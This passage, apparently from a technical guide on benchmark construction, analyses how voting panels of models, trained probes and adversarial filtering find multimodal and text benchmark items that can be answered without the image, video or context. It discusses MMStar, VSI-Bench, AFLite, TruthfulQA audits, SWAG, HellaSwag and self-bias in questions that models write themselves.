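MMStar's rule keeps an item only if at most two of the eight models answer it correctly, so their average score on the surviving items cannot exceed 25%, as long as their answers stay the same. After experts had picked the final 1,500 items, the eight models scored between 12.2% and 23.1%, while random guessing would have scored 24.6%. The MMStar researchers tested these and 14 smaller models and took the low scores as validation that the items needed their images. The eight models' scores are no evidence of that,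 because the filter itself kept them low. The smaller models did not vote, so their scores are some evidence, but a small model may be too weak to find a shortcut. Refusals probably lowered some of the scores too. The highest score, 26.4%, came from the smallest model, and the researchers suggest that it refused less often than the others.

On V2P-Bench, the models' low scores without the video seem to come almost entirely from refusals. Without it, GPT-4o scored 1.4% on the finished benchmark, Gemini-2.5-Pro 9.6% and a Qwen model outside the panel 3.0%. Zhao and colleagues say these scores show that their pipeline removed the questions that common sense could answer. But each question has four options, and the correct answers are spread almost evenly over the four letters, so a model that always gave the same letter would score at least 23.1%. GPT-4o and the Qwen model must therefore have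 mostly chosen no option.

The filter may have had the same problem. If two right answers from either model were enough to remove a question, a model that guessed and repeated its guess on every try would have removed about 437 of the 1,747 questions by luck, but the filter removed only 94. If both models had to be right, luck alone could explain the 94 removals, but GPT-4o should then have scored about 20% on the remaining questions. Either way, the models probably declined to answer most of the questions, so the filter left those questions untested.

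The selection effect is weaker when the rule is lenient. In the imaginary pool, removing only the items that all three models get right leaves a panel member scoring 30% and an outsider scoring 35%. The panel member's score is above chance, which is rightly a concern. If MINERVA's consensus meant that all four models had to answer correctly, their scores of 19% to 23% on five-option items are better evidence than MMStar's scores, because the filter itself would have lowered MINERVA's very little. This assumes the four models are fairly independent. If they always agreed, removing the items they all got right would leave each of them with a score of zero.

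### Models that agree too often

The calculations so far assume that the models guess independently. If all three models always chose the same option, the second and third votes would change nothing, and every voting rule would keep 525 sound and 60 leaking items. The table also shows an intermediate case, where the models give the same answer on half of the items and answer independently on the rest.

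| Rule: remove the item if | Independent models | Same answer on half of the items | Always the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| any model gets it right | 295 sound, 2 leaking | 410 sound, 31 leaking | 525 sound, 60 leaking |
| at least two get it right | 591 sound, 31 leaking | 558 sound, 46 leaking | 525 sound, 60 leaking |
| all three get it right | 689 sound, 146 leaking | 607 sound, 103 leaking | 525 sound, 60 leaking |

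Shared answers weaken the strict rule most. Its great advantage was that it missed almost no leaking items with three separate models, but when half of the answers are shared, the number it misses rises from 2 to 31.

Real models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 vision-language models from eight families (groups of models with similar designs and training, such as the Qwen2.5-VL models) on three image benchmarks. On VQAv2, the correlation between two models' results across questions averaged 0.67 for models in the same family and 0.53 for models in different families. Bugaud also calculated the *effective dimensionality* of the models' errors, which would be 17 if the errors were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. It was 2.86 on VQAv2 and between 2.5 and 3.6 across the three benchmarks.

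A rough formula that Bugaud uses for votes from one model family gives a similar result. If *n* models have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.67 are therefore worth about 1.4 independent models.

These figures exaggerate the problem for a filter, because part of the correlation comes from some questions being easier than others. In the imaginary pool, the results of two models have a correlation of 0.26, although neither influences the other, because both do better on the leaking items. Agreement of this kind helps a filter find those items, but agreement is harmful when the models all favour the same option when guessing on a sound item, or all miss the same shortcut.

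Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often the two had picked the same wrong option. They used the published answers of 71 models on Helm and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard, two sites that compare models on exam-style questions. Pairs agreed 60% of the time on Helm, where random choice among three wrong options would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options and random choice would give 13%.

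Pairs of models from the same developer agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, with other characteristics held constant. A shared architecture added nearly 8 points on Hugging Face; the researchers could not include architecture in the Helm analysis. More accurate models also agreed more often about their wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. This makes choosing a panel harder, because the models best at finding shortcuts also share the most mistakes.

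Models with different names can also make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

In both studies, the models saw the complete question, including any image, so applying the results to blind answers is an inference. It seems reasonable, because models that have learned from similar data will probably have similar expectations about a picture they can't see. But a model that can't see a diagram might guess more randomly than one that has misread it, and then blind answers would overlap less.

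Suppose two models choose the same option on 60% of the sound items, regardless of which answer is right. Both will be right on 60% × 25% = 15% of the sound items, compared with about 6% if they guessed independently. A rule that removes items that both models get right would then remove more than twice as many sound items as the binomial formula predicts.

A benchmark builder need not rely on these studies and can check whether the models guess independently from their answers without the context. For each pair of models, the builder can take the four-option questions that both got wrong and count how often they chose the same wrong option. A share near one third suggests that the models guess independently, although a wrong option that attracts every model will raise it. A share near 100% means that the two models effectively count as one.

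### Which models to put on the panel

RECON shows that a panel's make-up can matter more than its size. Two of its three models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, come from OpenAI, and the third is Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under a rule that removes an item when at least two of the three models answer it correctly, Gemini's vote would never change the result if the two OpenAI models always gave the same answer. They surely disagree sometimes, since one is much smaller than the other, but models from three developers would have been a better choice for the same cost. MMMU-Pro used one model each from Meta, Alibaba, 01.AI and Mistral.

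A builder who wants several models from one family could adapt Bugaud's method, in which the models in each family vote among themselves and then each family casts one vote. On the 2.5% of VQAv2 questions where the best model was right but the ordinary weighted vote was wrong, this raised accuracy from 0% to 26%. It also lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on a much larger group of easy questions, because weak families gained influence. Bugaud used the method to get more right answers, not to filter items, so its value in a filter is untested. Counting families when deciding how many votes an item needs is simpler and takes no extra work.

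The models' ability matters at least as much as their independence. In the imaginary pool, each model got 80% of the leaking items right. If each got only 50% right, the two-of-three rule would keep 150 leaking items instead of 31, and 20% of the survivors would leak. Even removing every item that any model got right would leave 38 leaking items, or 11% of the survivors. A single model that got 95% of the leaking items right would do better on its own, leaving 15 leaking items among 540 survivors.

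A builder who can run only a few models should start with the strongest available, add strong models from other developers, and leave out small ones whose votes mostly reflect luck. If one correct answer is enough to remove a question, a weak model removes sound questions by guessing and finds few of the shortcuts. If every model must answer correctly before a question is removed, a weak model that misses a shortcut keeps the flawed question in the benchmark.

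### Matching the rule to the pool

No rule is best for every benchmark, but the builder can work out which is best once the two mistakes have a price. In the imaginary pool, moving from "all three" to "two of three" loses another 98 sound items and removes another 115 leaking ones. Moving on to "any" loses another 295 sound items to remove only 29 more leaking ones. It follows that:

- "All three" is best if keeping a leaking item is less costly than losing about 0.85 of a sound one.
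- "Two of three" is best if keeping a leaking item costs as much as losing between about 0.85 and 10 sound ones.
- "Any" is best if it costs more than that.

Removing an item after a single correct answer suits a builder who has far more items than the benchmark needs. MMStar's researchers had 22,401 existing items and wanted 1,500, so losing thousands of sound ones did little damage, and they could have used a stricter rule. RECON can also lose many questions, because a program can generate more. B-Clean, a procedure for cleaning existing benchmarks, also removes an item after one correct answer. However, if some subjects are easier to guess than others, this strict rule may use up the questions in those subjects first. MMMU-Pro needed 60 questions in each of 30 subjects, so the smallest subject, not the whole pool, limited how strict its filter could be.

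Requiring every model to agree suits a small pool of items that took a lot of work to write and contain few leaks. MINERVA's questions were written by hand, each with an explanation of the reasoning that averaged 92 words, and Nagrani and colleagues say that very few could be guessed from the text. Suppose that only 30 out of 1,000 four-option items leak. The two-of-three rule would remove 152 sound items to catch 27 leaking ones. Unanimity would remove about 15 of each, and the leaks it missed would make up only 1.5% of the remaining benchmark.

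A majority vote is a sensible choice for the cases in between, when a fair share of the items can be answered without the context and replacing a sound item takes some work. It is also less sensitive than the other two rules to a single model that guesses luckily or refuses to answer.

The panel's blind accuracy on the full pool before filtering gives a rough idea of which case applies. If the panel answers 25% of sound items and 80% of leaking items correctly, the share of items that leak is (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.55. An accuracy of 41.5% suggests that 30% of items leak, as in the imaginary pool, and an accuracy of 27% suggests that less than 4% do. The 80% is a guess, and if the shortcuts are weaker, more items leak than the formula suggests. The estimate is still good enough to show whether a strict rule would delete mostly sound items.

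The builder can also have people review the items that are hardest to classify. With three models, these are the items that exactly two get right. The imaginary pool has 214 of them, and slightly more than half leak. Reviewers could keep the sound ones and rewrite the rest, while the filter automatically removes the 165 items that all three models get right. Reviewing the 324 items that only one model gets right would be much less useful, because fewer than one in eleven leaks.

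When experts will review the items anyway, running the filter first saves money because nobody has to be paid to examine the leaking items it removes. EXACT filtered its items first, then paid its 16 experts $50 an hour to watch the clips and judge the options. This saving is a reason to choose a stricter rule when new items are cheap and reviewers are expensive.

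## Training a probe on the benchmark's own text

A model on a filter panel answers each item without having learned anything from the others. Asked how many chairs are in a room it can't see, it may well guess four. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2", but this pattern is visible only across many items and their answers, so more models, more tries or a different voting rule would not help the panel detect it.

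The models later evaluated on the benchmark may have learned the pattern even if their developers didn't train them on the test itself. The experiment with VSI-Bench's templates showed that training on similar questions is enough.

A *trained probe* can find patterns like this before the benchmark is released. It is a classifier or language model that trains on part of the benchmark's text, with the right answers, and then answers the remaining items without the context. The builder must test it only on items it did not train on, or it could score well by memorising the answers.

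### Removing predictable items with AFLite

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues introduced AFLite in *WINOGRANDE* (2019) to build a large test of common sense. Each WinoGrande item is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it. In one, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, and the model has to work out who had less time to get ready for school. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions in pairs, called twins, that differ by a word or so and have opposite answers. Other workers checked the questions and accepted about 53,000.

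AFLite then worked as follows:

1. Train RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 6,000 of the items and discard those items. Use it to turn each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The embeddings stay frozen from here on, which keeps the later steps cheap.
2. Pick 10,000 items at random and train a linear classifier to predict the right option from the embedding. Let it predict the answers to all the other items. Do this 64 times with different random splits.
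3. Give each item a *predictability score*: the share of right predictions among the classifiers that did not train on it.
4. Remove the 500 items with the highest scores, sparing any that score below 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when fewer than 500 items reach 0.75 or when no more than 10,000 items are left.

In the first round, each item falls outside about 50 of the 64 training sets. If 41 of those 50 classifiers choose the right option, the item scores 41/50 = 0.82 and is removed if that score is among the 500 highest. Otherwise, it gets a new score in the next round, which may be lower because similar items have been removed. An item that 36 of the 50 get right scores 0.72 and stays in the pool for that round. Scores become less precise as the pool shrinks. With about 12,000 items left, each gets only about 12 predictions, so nine right answers are enough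 to reach the threshold.

AFLite kept 12,282 of the 47,000 items, about a quarter. One pair it flagged is about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. A classifier can get both right by matching the pleasant word with the thing the monkey loved. A filter that counts words would miss this pattern because no individual word predicts the answer.

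Removing items one at a time also split up some of the twins. About a third of the final questions no longer have their twin, so their wording is not guaranteed to appear with both answers.

To check the result, Sakaguchi and colleagues measured the difference between the embeddings of items with answer 1 and those with answer 2, using KL divergence, where 0 means no difference. AFLite reduced the divergence from 2.53 to 0.12, while random removal left it at 2.51 and a filter based on word statistics left it at 2.42. But AFLite used these same embeddings to choose which items to remove, so the check has the same weakness as retesting a filter panel on its own surviving items.

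AFLite's classifiers work from embeddings of the whole sentence, so AFLite may remove an item because it contains a shortcut or because its meaning is easy to grasp, which makes it partly a difficulty filter. RoBERTa's results suggest that some of the removed items were useful for training. It scored 74.7% on the filtered test after training on 10,234 questions drawn from the unfiltered collection, but no better than chance after training on the 9,248 filtered training questions. RoBERTa must have learned something from the removed items that works on the items AFLite kept, either real ability or a shortcut that the filter had missed.

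Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, gave the method a formal basis. For a set of items *S*, the expected accuracy of the classifiers on items they did not train on is the average of the predictability scores:

R(*S*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ score(*i*), summed over the items *i* in *S*.

The ideal filter would find the subset of at least *n* items with the lowest R. There are too many subsets to check, so AFLite removes the items that contribute most to R and then recalculates the scores.

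One test of AFLite used artificial data in which the items with a shortcut were known. The points lay in concentric rings, which no straight line can separate, and three quarters of them had an extra feature that revealed their ring. AFLite removed many of the points with this feature. A linear classifier could then no longer solve the task, but a more flexible one still could. This test favours AFLite because the shortcut is simpler than the task.

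On SNLI, the inference dataset described earlier, filtering reduced the best model's accuracy from 92% to 62%. This drop alone shows only that the remaining items are harder, so a comparison of training sets is more informative. Le Bras and colleagues trained one model on the 182,000 items that AFLite kept and another on 182,000 chosen at random, then tested both on items where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it. The model trained on filtered data got 94.1% right and the other 56.6%. Even a model trained on all 550,000 items got 88.4%. Training on the removed items had apparently led models to rely on shared words. However, on items that need world knowledge, the model trained on the random subset did better, with 56.4% against 53.9%.

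### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues designed a probe that is not given the image or video, so it tests for shortcuts more directly than AFLite does. Their Test-set Stress-Test divides a benchmark into five parts. A text-only model, Qwen2-7B, trains on the questions, options and answers in four parts and then answers the questions in the fifth. The process repeats for each part, so every item gets a score from a copy of the model that did not train on it. The score is the probability the model gives to the right option for a multiple-choice item, and partial credit based on how close the answer is for a numerical item.

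Subtracting the same model's score before training separates what it already knew from what it learned from the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all items | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice only | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
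| MMMU, multiple choice only | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The gains come from unrounded scores.)

The untrained model scores about 25 on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice items and MMStar, so an ordinary blind test would not distinguish them. VSI-Bench's questions are hard to guess because they are about particular rooms, and general knowledge is little help in working out which object appears first in a particular video. But the questions come from a small set of templates, and some objects tend to appear in the same position in the right answers. A model can learn this pattern from a few thousand examples. MMStar's items come from several older benchmarks and passed a blind filter and expert review, so they have less in common for a probe to learn.

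Some of the difference may be due to the amount of training data. The probe trained on about 4,100 items at a time for VSI-Bench, but only 1,200 for MMStar and fewer than 700 for MMMU. Brown and colleagues treat a small gain as a lower bound, because a stronger probe might produce a larger one. The gain also depends on the scoring. On MMMU, it is 5.4 points instead of −0.7 if only the model's top choice counts.

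Questions about the same scene can inflate the result, because the probe may learn facts about the scene from one question and use them to answer another. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene in the same fold, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0.

They also built a simpler probe, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees), using hand-made features such as the average size of each type of object. It trains in seconds, and they could see which features it relied on. On questions about object size, nearly all its success came from the average for the object's type. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench measure 90.4 cm on average, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a model can answer without looking at the dishwasher in question. The average is of little use for ceiling lights, which have a mean size of 71.8 cm and a standard deviation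 of 55.8 cm. Benchmark builders can drop the dishwasher questions or look for dishwashers of more unusual sizes.

Probes agree much less about individual items than about whole benchmarks. Of the 200 VSI-Bench items that the language model ranked as most worth removing, only 68 were among the random forest's top 1,000, compared with about 39 expected by chance. Replacing Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B changed about 40% of the top 1,000. An item's score is therefore weak evidence about that item, even when the benchmark's overall score clearly shows a problem.

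### Pruning a pattern that no single item contains

When too many answers are "2", their proportion needs correcting, but none of the items is faulty by itself. If a question asks how many chairs are in a room, and the room does contain two, a model that hasn't learned the pattern still needs the context to answer. Deleting the items with the highest scores, the obvious next step, would therefore remove questions that are individually sound.

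Suppose a benchmark has 100 counting questions, of which 52 have the answer "2", 20 have "3", 14 have "4" and 14 have "5". A model that always answers "2" scores 52%. A probe will give all 52 of those questions high scores, but deleting them all would leave 48 questions on which a model that always answers "3" scores 42%. Deleting only 32 of them would leave 68 questions on which the best fixed answer scores 29%.

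For this reason, Brown and colleagues recommend removing items in batches and training the probe again after each one. They call this Iterative Bias Pruning. It stops after removing a set number of items or when no remaining item scores above a threshold.

They built their main pruned benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, by writing separate rules for each type of question instead of using this procedure. The rules relied on statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its type, and they removed 2,768 of the 5,130 items, or 54%. The blind score of LLaVA-Video-7B, the video model that had trained on VSI-Bench's templates, fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The advantage of seeing the video therefore grew from 12.4 points to 16.7.

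Any large deletion could change that advantage, so they also removed 54% of the items at random, ten times. The advantage stayed at 12.4 points on average, so the earlier change came from which items were removed. Cambrian-S, another model with a high blind score, showed a similar effect, with its advantage rising from 19.2 to 26.0, compared with 19.4 under random removal. The advantages of five models with lower blind scores changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points, as expected, because removing a pattern has little effect on a model that hasn't learned it.

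The pruned benchmark still has shortcuts, since training on the templates raises LLaVA-Video's blind score on it by 11.7 points. The pruning rules also changed the mix of questions. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so scores on the original and pruned versions are not comparable. Brown and colleagues released the pruned version as a separate benchmark and did not run their probe on it again.

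Automatic pruning had a smaller effect. Brown and colleagues used the random forest's scores to rank the items within each type of question and removed 54% of them. The advantage of seeing the video rose to 14.1 points when they removed the same share of every type, and to 14.5 or 14.7 when they removed as many of each type as the hand-written rules had. Removing 19.5% of the items without balancing the types did no better than random removal.

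On MMMU, pruning had no clear effect. Brown and colleagues removed the 100 multiple-choice items on which training had helped the probe most. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's advantage from seeing the image rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, but 1,000 random removals of the same size gave values from 4.6 to 8.8. The probe had learned little from MMMU, so this result is expected if pruning only works on learnable patterns. It is weak support, though, because the same model's advantage hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased either.

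### Auditing the wording of the answers

A probe can be much simpler than a language model. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) uses six features of an answer's wording to audit TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions. The current version of TruthfulQA has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. The features are the number of negation words, whether the answer starts with one, the rate of hedging words such as "probably", the number of words, their average length and the proportion of distinct words.

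A linear classifier given only these features, without the question, distinguished true answers from false ones with an accuracy of 0.689. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one, was 0.715, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Most of this performance came from negation. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones.

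Their cleaning method, Audit-Prune, removes the pairs that contribute most to such differences. For each pair *i* and feature *f*, it takes the difference between the true and false answer, Δ(*i*, *f*), in standard deviations. The pair's score is

*b*(*i*) = Σ |*w*(*f*)| × |Δ(*i*, *f*)|,

where *w*(*f*) is the classifier's weight for the feature and the sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the benchmark as a whole. A pair whose true answer has more negations therefore gets a high score, while one whose false answer has more gets nothing for that feature. Audit-Prune deletes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats until the AUC is no higher than 0.53. It then goes back through the deleted pairs and restores any that do not push the AUC above that limit.

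This left 476 pairs, including 89 that the last step had restored. Namjoo and colleagues compared this set with sets of the same size produced by AFLite and by random removal.

| Method | Accuracy of the six-feature classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Audit-Prune | 0.522 | 0.528 |
| AFLite | 0.581 | 0.603 |
| Random removal | 0.692 | 0.715 |

Audit-Prune was bound to do well in this comparison because it chose its pairs using the measure in the table. The comparison shows that AFLite, which removes items whose answers can be predicted from their embeddings, can leave behind an obvious cue that a benchmark builder could have named in advance. It doesn't show which method leaves fewer shortcuts overall. Namjoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small language model, trained on TruthfulQA's answers without the questions, got 83% right. The six features evidently miss a lot, so a model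 like that might still do well on the 476 pairs.

A more basic objection is that "no" is often the right answer to a misconception. Someone who knows that swallowed watermelon seeds do not grow in the stomach will choose the negative answer without using a shortcut. Namjoo and colleagues accept that negation is often appropriate, but argue that the wording of a general test of truthfulness should not reveal so much about the answers.

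Both points are right, because a high score on the benchmark can come from factual knowledge or from a tendency to choose denials. Deleting pairs reduces the advantage of choosing denials but also narrows the test. Audit-Prune kept 6 of 22 pairs about superstitions and 3 of 16 about nutrition, but 13 of 15 about places that people confuse. A builder who wants to measure belief in superstitions would do better to add questions where the denial is false. Denial would then no longer be a useful cue, and the original questions could stay, but somebody would have to write the new questions and check the facts.

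Another experiment suggests that the cue misleads models that learn from TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs, in which the false answer had the negation, hedging and extra length and the true one was a plain statement. They checked the facts in each pair. They then trained classifiers on several language models' embeddings of the TruthfulQA answers. With Llama-3.2-3B's embeddings, the classifier got 26.7% of the new pairs right after training on the full benchmark, 24.2% after training on random sets of 476 pairs, and 45.0% after training on the cleaned set. Guessing would get 50%, so even the cleaned set seems to keep some of the misleading pattern. On 131 pairs written without regard to style, cleaning made no significant difference to any of the nine classifiers based on language models.

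The objection about negation does not apply to HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and made-up answers. Its made-up answers average 11.2 words and its correct ones 2.3, but length does not make an answer false. The same six features gave an AUC of 0.973, which fell to 0.544 without the features related to length. HaluBench, a later benchmark, took 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval and has the same fault. On MedHallu, which contains correct and made-up medical answers, the six features gave an AUC of 0.821 and word count alone gave 0.710, so matching the lengths would solve only part of the problem.

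### SUREON's mixture of trained and untrained models

*SUREON* (Perez, Rau and colleagues, 2026) used trained probes as members of a filter panel. Its benchmark asks about surgical videos, and most of the questions have seven options, so chance is about 14%. Without the video, Qwen3-VL-8B got 27.7% of the refined questions right with no further training, and a copy trained on the text of such questions got 72.5%. A filter that relied on the model without this training would have missed most of the clues in the text.

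To filter the training questions, they used three versions of this model: one untrained, one trained blind on the final distractors, and one trained blind on an earlier set of distractors. They split the source videos into four groups so that no trained version answered questions about videos from its own training set. For the validation questions, which later supplied the benchmark, they added a version that was trained with the videos but tested without them. This version can reveal shortcuts that a model learns while it appears to be learning from video.

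Each of the three versions answered every question five times, and the filter removed a question if any version got it right at least three times. This removed 100,532 of 161,667 training questions, or 62%. If the versions guessed independently of one another, chance would remove about 7% of sound questions when each version guessed afresh on every try, and about 37% when each version always repeated its first guess. Both figures are well below 62%.

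The panel's weakness is that all its members are copies of one fairly small model. Without the video, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 31.8% and GPT-5.1 scored 25.8% on the finished benchmark of 340 questions, where chance is 14.6%. These models probably contain more surgical knowledge than an 8-billion-parameter model does, and no amount of training on the benchmark's text would have given the panel that knowledge. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that a different family of models might have removed different questions.

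Perez and colleagues also trained a stronger blind version of Qwen and redrew each validation question's distractors, up to 32 times, until this version failed the question. The blind accuracy of a Qwen model trained on SUREON fell from 36.5% to 21.4%, as expected, since a model of the same kind had selected the distractors. Gemma-4-31B, which had no part in the filtering, went from 23.2% to 22.9%. They take its low score as evidence that the questions are hard for models other than Qwen. But Gemma had not trained on the questions' text, so we can't tell from its score whether a trained Gemma would find patterns that Qwen missed.

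### When to use a panel, a probe or both

A builder can decide by running both tests on the unfiltered items and comparing the results.

| Blind accuracy of strong ready-made models | Gain from training a probe | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Small | Neither test has found much | Keep the items |
| Near chance | Large | Patterns in the templates or answers | Rebalance the answers or change the templates, and prune if that is impossible |
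| Well above chance | Small | General knowledge, or leaked questions | Remove items with a panel |
| Well above chance | Large | Both | Use a panel and a probe |

MMMU belongs in the third row. GPT-4o got more than half of its multiple-choice questions right blind, but the probe learned almost nothing, so pruning by what the probe learned would leave most of those questions in. VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions are closer to the second row, though GPT-4o's 34.0% suggests that a strong model can guess some of them. SUREON's unfiltered questions belong in the fourth row.

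If there is time for only one test, the way the items were produced is a good guide to which to choose. Templates, a single generator model or a small group of writers following the same instructions tend to produce repeated patterns, which a probe is more likely to find than a panel of models. A panel is the better choice for a few hundred exam questions from many sources, because they give a probe little to learn from. In either case, an audit of simple features such as length and negation is worth doing and takes seconds.

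A builder who uses both the panel and the probe should run the probe last, on the items about to be released, because the panel's removals can create a pattern. For example, if the panel's models tend to guess the longest option, they will remove many sound items whose longest option is right, and a model trained on the remaining items could learn to avoid the longest option.

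## When a language model also writes the questions or the wrong answers

Writing items by hand is slow, so many benchmark builders use a language model, called the *generator model*, to write the questions, the distractors or both. This can create new shortcuts.

In the simplest case, a person writes the right answer and a model writes the distractors. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) is a benchmark built from video captions, in which the task is to choose what happens next. In one item, a man pours egg batter into a pan. The right ending, taken from a real caption, is that he moves the pan around to shuffle the eggs. In two of the machine-written distractors, he "stirs the dough into a kite" and "swirls the stir under the adhesive". Anyone can reject those without having read about the batter. A model trained on thousands of such items can also learn subtler signs of machine writing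 and pick the human-written ending without working out which option makes sense.

Even when the generator writes the question and all the options, the options' lengths can reveal the right answer, as in HaluEval and MedHallu. Other models may also have learned from much of the same text as the generator, and so associate similar features with a right answer.

### Replacing the distractors that are easy to reject

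SWAG's builders tried to remove such cues with a loop that they called adversarial filtering:

1. Have a language model write 1,023 different wrong endings for each item, and make nine of them the current distractors.
2. Pick 80% of the items at random and train a classifier, the *discriminator*, to tell their real endings from the generated ones.
3. In the other 20%, find distractors that the discriminator rates below the real ending. Replace two of them per item with unused endings that it rates higher.
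4. Split the items again and repeat until the discriminator's accuracy stops falling.
5. Show crowd workers the real ending with five of the distractors, and discard any distractor that they call gibberish or think the best ending.

The generator was an LSTM, an older type of neural network. The discriminator combined four simple classifiers that used features such as length, common words and how predictable the text was. The discriminator's accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. On the finished benchmark, where chance is 25%, the best system at the time scored 59.2%. A different system scored about 43% when given only the endings, so the loop had not removed every cue. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle cues probably remained.

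BERT, a stronger language model released the same year, soon scored 86.7% on SWAG, close to the human score of 88%. To find out how, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, trained and tested BERT on versions of SWAG with parts missing. It scored 74.8% with only the endings, and 60.4% when the words of each ending were also shuffled. BERT seems to have learned mostly to distinguish captions written by people from text written by an LSTM.

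They reran the loop with BERT as the discriminator. On endings from SWAG's LSTM, BERT's accuracy never fell much below 75%. Even the most convincing endings differed recognisably from real captions, so filtering couldn't help much. When GPT, a stronger generator, wrote the endings, BERT's accuracy dropped below 30%.

The discriminator has to be strong too. On items made from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, BERT-Large scored about 41% when it did the filtering itself, but 63% when the smaller BERT-Base did it. The loop therefore works best against models no better than the discriminator, and later models are usually better. LLaMA-2, for example, did well on HellaSwag in Balepur and colleagues' tests when given only the answer options.

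A strong generator has the opposite problem, because some of its "wrong" endings are reasonable. When GPT wrote the wrong endings for short video captions, BERT scored 25.5%, but people scored only 60%. Zellers and colleagues had workers flag the realistic ones and replaced them, which raised the human score to 94% and also raised BERT's score. The WikiHow endings were about three times as long, which gave GPT more chances to make a mistake that people would notice. People scored 93.5% on these before any endings were replaced.

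If the endings are too long, however, the discriminator also detects the mistakes. BERT's final accuracy was 35% on one-sentence endings, 40% on two sentences and 50% on three. HellaSwag uses two sentences and calls this a "Goldilocks zone", where people see the mistakes but BERT mostly misses them. Such a zone exists only while people are better than the discriminator at spotting nonsense, so a builder using current models may not find one for text this simple.

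HellaSwag's discriminator also seems to have read the context with each ending, as BERT normally did on SWAG. The loop could therefore have replaced distractors because they contradicted the context, even though a good distractor is one that only the context rules out. This makes the loop partly a difficulty filter. To remove only shortcuts, a builder has to run the discriminator blind, without the context, as SUREON did when it redrew distractors until a blind model failed.

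### Questions about things that do not exist

*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can guess one another's answers to questions about made-up concepts. Thirteen models from four families (GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3) wrote 8,840 four-option questions in 17 academic subjects. For half of them, the *direct questions*, the model invented a question and decided which option was right. For the other half, the *context questions*, it first wrote a textbook paragraph about the concept and then a question that the paragraph answered. All 13 models then tried every question, without the paragraphs and with the options shuffled.

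The models got 54% of the direct questions and 86% of the context questions right, where chance is 25%. These figures exclude refusals, but the models answered almost all of the context questions. Their high score on those questions without seeing the context is a problem for benchmarks that rely on generated passages about fictional subjects to keep out prior knowledge. The models are unlikely to have memorised the facts, since Google searches found nothing relevant for more than 90% of the concepts.

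Models did only slightly better on questions that they or a related model had written. On direct questions, they averaged about 57% on questions they had written themselves and 53% on other models' questions, and the best scorers mostly came from the question writer's own family. On context questions, the averages were 87% and 86%, and the same few strong models did best almost regardless of which model wrote the question. The main risk for a benchmark with generated passages is therefore that every recent model can guess the answers, whichever family wrote the questions.

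Zhou and colleagues explained only part of this success. In most models' context questions, the right option was the longest more than half of the time, but always choosing the longest would not score 86%. The researchers also tried to guess the answers to 340 questions themselves, and got 35% of the direct questions and 55% of the context questions right. The models were evidently using cues that people miss, so human review of generated options cannot replace a blind test.

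Older models can't replace recent ones as filters. GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model that predates ChatGPT, guessed little better than chance, while Mistral 7B, which is newer and much smaller, did well even before any chat training. When a generator wrote five questions in a row, the later ones were somewhat easier to guess than the first, so starting a new session for each question may help slightly.

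### The advantage of taking one's own test

A model may also do unusually well on a benchmark it wrote when it has all the material it needs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, call this *self-bias*. They first divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models on the same benchmark, which gives its relative score and allows for differences in difficulty. Then:

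self-bias = relative score on the model's own benchmark − relative score on a human-written benchmark

Suppose a model scores 66% on a benchmark it wrote, where the reference models average 60%, and 50% on a human-written one, where they also average 50%. Its score relative to the reference average is 1.10 on the first and 1.00 on the second, so its self-bias is the difference, 0.10. Across seven models, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics, with MATH as the human-written benchmark, and 0.058 in language understanding, with MMLU-Pro.

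They also estimated three sources of self-bias separately:

| Source | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | The model wrote new keys for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of topics | Another model, o3-mini, reworded the model's questions and wrote the keys | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Writing style | The model reworded human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

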